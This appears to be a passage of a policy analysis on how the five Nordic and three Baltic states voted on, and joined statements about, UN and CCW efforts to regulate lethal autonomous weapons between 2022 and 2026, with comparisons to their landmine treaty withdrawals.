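The withdrawals drew heavy criticism. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said he was "gravely alarmed". Campaigners argue that the mines mainly harm civilians and that this harm outweighs any tactical benefit. Self-destruct mechanisms reduce the danger, but they can fail.

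### How far the landmine comparison goes

The withdrawals show that these governments will give up a binding ban if they see it as a military handicap. Russia, China and the United States never joined the Ottawa Convention, and they could also stay out of a LAWS treaty made outside the CCW. A CCW protocol would be just as hard to leave in wartime, because under Article 9 of the CCW a party at war stays bound until the conflict ends. A cautious defence ministry therefore has some reason to prefer guidelines.

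Lithuania's decision to leave the Ottawa Convention is good evidence that it opposes bans on weapons it considers useful, but much weaker evidence that it opposes binding rules in general. The convention bans every anti-personnel mine, however carefully an army uses it, while the two-tier approach would leave many autonomous weapons legal, subject to limits. A closer parallel is the CCW's Amended Protocol II, which restricts how armies use landmines without banning them all. In the First Committee speech defending its decision to leave the Ottawa Convention, Lithuania said it would continue to implement that protocol.

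The threat from Russia may help explain Baltic caution, but other governments that border Russia have reached different conclusions. Finland is the best comparison because it has a much longer border with Russia than any Baltic state and left the landmine treaty for similar reasons. Yet it would accept either a binding or a non-binding instrument on LAWS, and it signed the *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), which no Baltic state did. Norway also borders Russia and wants binding prohibitions.

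There is also a security case for clear limits. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) quotes that year's First Committee resolution on the risks of an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of these weapons to armed groups. A small country next to Russia is badly exposed to several of these risks. Autonomous weapons make up for its shortage of soldiers only until the larger side has them too and can field more. If an autonomous system misread a border incident, the fighting could start on Baltic territory.

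In its *UNGA 1C80* statement, the Netherlands shared this concern and accepted that autonomous capabilities are a military necessity. It wanted clear measures wherever existing law falls short, both to protect the international legal order and to give industry a framework for responsible innovation. The second reason should interest Estonia, because its robotics companies could sell abroad more easily if their customers applied the same rules.

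Limits would not directly protect anyone from Russia if it ignored them, but they might make its conduct easier to condemn and discourage other countries from supplying it. The security argument is strong against a general ban on autonomy or a requirement for constant radio contact, which a defender could not maintain under jamming, but weak against a ban on weapons whose effects a commander cannot anticipate or control, because the draft articles already rule those out. The difficulty of verification does not favour guidelines over a treaty either, since outsiders would find it just as hard to check whether Russia was following guidelines.

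## How the eight states voted and what they signed

All eight states voted for the First Committee's 2025 resolution on LAWS, and none voted against the stronger 2026 resolution. However, Latvia and Lithuania abstained on the parts of the 2025 resolution that mention future negotiations and a binding treaty, and of the eight, only the Nordic states signed a September 2025 call to start negotiating.

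The votes in the table come from the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025), which records how each country voted on draft L.41 and on eleven of its paragraphs. The last two columns show which states joined that year's two main joint statements.

| | L.41 as a whole | Paragraph on future negotiations | Paragraph noting calls for a binding treaty | May 2025: keep the talks in the GGE | September 2025: ready to negotiate |
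|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Yes | Yes | Yes | Did not join | Joined |
| Sweden | Yes | Yes | Yes | Joined | Joined |
| Finland | Yes | Yes | Yes | Joined | Joined |
| Denmark | Yes | Yes | Yes | Joined | Joined |
| Iceland | Yes | Yes | Yes | Did not join | Joined |
| Estonia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Joined | Did not join |
| Latvia | Yes | Abstained | Abstained | Joined | Did not join |
| Lithuania | Yes | Abstained | Abstained | Joined | Did not join |

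None of these columns shows directly whether a state thinks the rules should be binding. The vote on the binding treaty paragraph comes closest, but delegations were only deciding whether to take note of the Secretary-General's call for one.

### From asking for views to calling for negotiations

The General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, in 2023, was mostly procedural. It requested a report from the Secretary-General and, as Stop Killer Robots (2023) noted, put LAWS on the agenda for the following year. Russia voted against it because it saw the resolution as an attempt to move the subject out of the CCW.

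The United States voted for it. According to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), the American delegate said that the time was "not right to begin negotiating a legally binding instrument" and that states first had to clarify how IHL applies. She also opposed any parallel process outside the CCW. So a government could support the 2023 resolution while opposing treaty negotiations. (Lithuania's Paulauskas chaired the meeting.)

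The 2024 resolution went further by ordering talks in New York that every UN member could attend, including states outside the CCW. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) gives the First Committee result as 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions. In the full Assembly that December, the vote was 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. The United Nations names Belarus, North Korea and Russia as the three against, so none of the eight opposed the resolution. It does not name the 15 that abstained. The Baltic states may have had a reason to abstain, because they wanted to keep the subject in the GGE.

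The vote totals measure support only roughly because they also depend on which delegations are present. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* attributes the increase from 161 to 166 to five countries, including Botswana and Grenada, that recorded yes votes in the Assembly. The comparable Assembly total in 2023 was 152.

In 2025 the sponsors shifted the focus back to the CCW talks in Geneva. Their draft resolution, L.41, calls on the CCW's parties to "work towards completing the set of elements for an instrument", with a view to future negotiations. It does not mandate more talks in New York and only encourages states to "conduct further exchanges". Stop Killer Robots, which wanted immediate negotiations on a binding treaty, found this extremely disappointing. But the change probably made the resolution easier to support for governments that mainly wanted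 to keep the talks in the CCW. The First Committee adopted it by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, and the General Assembly by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions.

The 2026 draft, L.37, asked the parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems". The sponsors dropped the earlier request to complete the elements because these were finished by then. Support in the committee rose to 163 votes even though the demand was stronger. The same five countries voted against in both years.

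Nine states abstained on L.37, and Løvold does not identify them. This matters most for Latvia and Lithuania, because the main demand of L.37 was the point on which they had abstained a year earlier. If both voted yes, they had moved towards negotiations, but the totals alone do not show how they voted.

### What the paragraph votes of 2025 show

Any delegation can ask the First Committee to vote separately on a paragraph, which lets governments support a resolution while showing which parts they dislike. The five Nordic states and Estonia voted for all eleven paragraphs put to a separate vote. Latvia abstained on three and Lithuania on four.

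Latvia and Lithuania abstained on the call to finish the elements with a view to negotiations. They also abstained on a preamble paragraph noting the Secretary-General's calls for a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. A vote for this paragraph did not imply agreement with those calls, and the United Kingdom voted for it while sponsoring draft articles that create no new obligations. Estonia's yes vote is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a treaty. Latvia's and Lithuania's abstentions are more informative, because the paragraph would not have committed either state to anything.

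The third paragraph on which both abstained recalled the Secretary-General's report on LAWS and noted the 2025 talks in New York "with appreciation". Their abstention fits the statement they had joined in May, which warned against a process outside the GGE. But Estonia, Japan and the Republic of Korea had joined the same statement and voted for the paragraph, so the statement can't be the whole explanation. The two states may have objected instead to the report or to praising the talks, though they voted for the paragraph that encouraged further exchanges.

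Lithuania's fourth abstention was on the opening paragraph, which only recalled the resolutions of 2023 and 2024, so Lithuania probably had doubts about at least one of them. Poland also abstained on this paragraph and on the resolution as a whole.

The United States voted against the same three paragraphs on which Latvia and Lithuania abstained. It also opposed putting LAWS on the next year's agenda, which all eight Nordic and Baltic states supported. The roll call does not record reasons for these votes. But Latvia and Lithuania could have voted no on the paragraph about negotiations, as five countries did, or abstained on the whole resolution, as Poland did. They seem to have been reluctant to commit to negotiations but also unwilling to obstruct them.

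Estonia's record is the more surprising, since it has argued that existing law is enough. But the paragraph on future negotiations refers to "an instrument" without saying it must be binding, so Estonia could vote for it and still want only non-binding measures. Latvia's abstention is harder to reconcile with its speech to the same committee that autumn, in which it called meaningful human control indispensable.

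The three Baltic states had sponsored the 2025 draft articles with eight other countries, and the vote on future negotiations split that group:

- Australia, Canada, Czechia, Estonia, Poland and the United Kingdom voted for the paragraph.
- Japan, Latvia, Lithuania and the Republic of Korea abstained.
- The United States voted against it.

Sponsoring the draft articles therefore did not commit a government to opposing negotiations. Some of these states may have hoped to negotiate on the basis of the articles.

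At the 2023 meeting in New York that dealt with the first LAWS resolution, all eight states also voted for a resolution supporting the Ottawa Convention on landmines, which four of them began to leave within two years. Lithuania also voted for the resolution on the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which it has since left, while Estonia, Finland and Latvia abstained. These governments can therefore vote for a treaty they already belong to and then leave it when their view of the threat changes, and a vote for negotiations on a text that nobody has written yet is an even weaker commitment.

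### The joint statements

In October 2022, 70 states, including all eight, joined Austria's *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), delivered in the First Committee. They saw an urgent need for "appropriate rules and measures, such as principles, good practices, limitations and constraints". They also supported "internationally agreed rules and limits", but only where appropriate and necessary, and acknowledged that states might understand terms such as human control differently.

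The 2022 statement described the two-tier approach as an area where views in the CCW had moved closer. Signing it was a step for Estonia, given its position in 2018. But voluntary principles would satisfy the wording, and the United States signed as well. The statement therefore shows little more than that all eight states wanted governments to agree on something about autonomous weapons.

The statement Australia read in New York in May 2025 defended the GGE as the forum for the talks. It also welcomed an assurance from the sponsors of the 2024 resolution that the New York talks would support the GGE's mandate. It included no position on when negotiations should begin or whether their result should be binding.

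Norway and Iceland did not join the May statement, but there is no sign that they wanted a different forum. Norway spoke in its own name at the consultations, after the GGE chair's briefing and in the session on security. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists Sweden as the only other state of the eight to do so. In September, Norway and Iceland signed a text that called for negotiations inside the CCW.

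Brazil read out the joint statement to the GGE's September session on behalf of 39 CCW parties and three observer states. The signatories said states "can and should" use the negotiations themselves to settle any points still open. They praised the draft for its two tiers and for taking account of existing CCW protocols. The reference to protocols suggests many of them had a binding result in mind, but they jointly asked only for "an instrument".

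Denmark, Finland and Sweden signed both 2025 statements, as did six other countries, including France and Germany. The May statement concerned where to work and the September one concerned when to start negotiating, so a government can consistently hold that the CCW is the right place and that it has talked for long enough. Wanting an outcome that every state can accept is in some tension with pressing for negotiations that Russia and the United States resist. If the resistance continued, these governments would eventually have to give up one of these aims, but neither statement required them to choose.

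Brazil's group resubmitted its statement as a working paper for the CCW parties' annual meeting on 12 November, and again none of the three Baltic states endorsed it. *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (Varella, 2025) lists 44 endorsers, of which Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria were new. Hungary belongs to the EU and NATO, as the Baltic states do, so neither membership prevented the Baltic states from joining. The meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped its general debate, so delegations had no chance to explain their positions there.

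Brazil delivered an updated statement at the GGE's last session in September 2026 for 47 countries, which still regarded the text as a basis for negotiations within the CCW. Automated Decision Research counts 76 states, 70 of them CCW parties, that had backed negotiating on the text by then, through this or earlier statements. The five Nordic states are included because of their 2025 signatures. The organisation adds that some of the 76 have not explicitly supported a legally binding instrument, so even this list does not reliably show which states want a treaty.

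Norway and Sweden have also been the most vocal of the eight in Geneva. They are the only two of the eight that Automated Decision Research names among the states making five or more statements at the GGE's March 2026 session. The other governments have said less, so votes and signatures make up more of the evidence for their positions.

### The weeks before the Review Conference

Norway asked for more in October 2026 than it had in September, when it left room for guidelines alongside a binding instrument. Løvold reports that in the First Committee it wanted "a strong negotiation mandate for prohibitions and regulations". He treats this as part of an effort by pro-treaty countries to strengthen the draft mandate that Schialer had released on 23 October. Norway's wording fits that reading, though a political declaration could in principle also contain prohibitions. Norway's view that prohibitions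 must be binding comes from its 2024 reply to the Secretary-General.

Schialer and the conference's Swiss president began private consultations with missions in Geneva on 28 October. The First Committee voted on L.37 the next day, less than three weeks before the conference opened. That vote is the closest there is to a public count of positions on a negotiating mandate, because the conference worked by consensus, without a roll call. The consensus outcome also does not show how hard each delegation pushed. All five Nordic states had used the word "negotiate" in September 2025, and the final mandate omitted it. Their acceptance of the mandate does not show that they had changed their minds, since the alternative may have been no mandate.

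The outcome was more consistent with the Latvian and Lithuanian votes of 2025. Both countries had abstained on future negotiations and on noting the calls for a treaty, and the mandate includes no commitment to either negotiations or a treaty. In Løvold's account of the final night, however, the decisive objections came from Russia and the United States, so Latvia and Lithuania should not be credited with the result.

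### Military AI and voluntary commitments

The 2022 joint statement welcomed a planned Dutch conference on responsible military AI, which became the first REAIM summit. South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in 2024. The Netherlands and South Korea also lead a General Assembly resolution on AI in the military domain, separate from the one on LAWS. The First Committee adopted the 2025 version, L.46, by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions.

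According to the UN General Assembly, all eight Nordic and Baltic states co-sponsored L.46, a resolution on military AI, while none co-sponsored L.41. This is weak evidence that they prefer voluntary norms to a treaty, because governments with opposite views on binding rules for LAWS also sponsored L.46. These included Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland, which asked the Review Conference for a new protocol a year later, and Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland and the United Kingdom, which had sponsored the draft articles.

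Norway did not co-sponsor L.41, although it supports binding prohibitions more openly than any of the other seven states. Not co-sponsoring is therefore not good evidence that a state opposes such prohibitions.

A 2025 resolution on AI in the command systems of nuclear weapons is even less useful for this purpose. It called for human control and oversight, and passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The nine opponents listed by the United Nations include France, the United Kingdom and the United States, but none of the eight states. Those three are NATO's nuclear-armed members, so the vote probably reflected nuclear policy as much as views on AI.

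A government can endorse a voluntary text, such as a REAIM outcome document or the Political Declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023, whether it supports or opposes a treaty. Supporters can endorse such texts as a first step, or because they also want standards for software that a LAWS treaty would not cover, while opponents can endorse them as a substitute. The United States treated its declaration as a substitute in 2023, when it promoted the text and told the First Committee that it was too early to negotiate binding rules.

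A state that rejects voluntary norms is unlikely to want binding ones, but refusing to support a text does not always mean rejecting its norms. Governments sometimes object to the wording or the sponsors instead. In 2025 the United States voted against several paragraphs of L.46, although it had launched its own declaration on much the same subject two years earlier.
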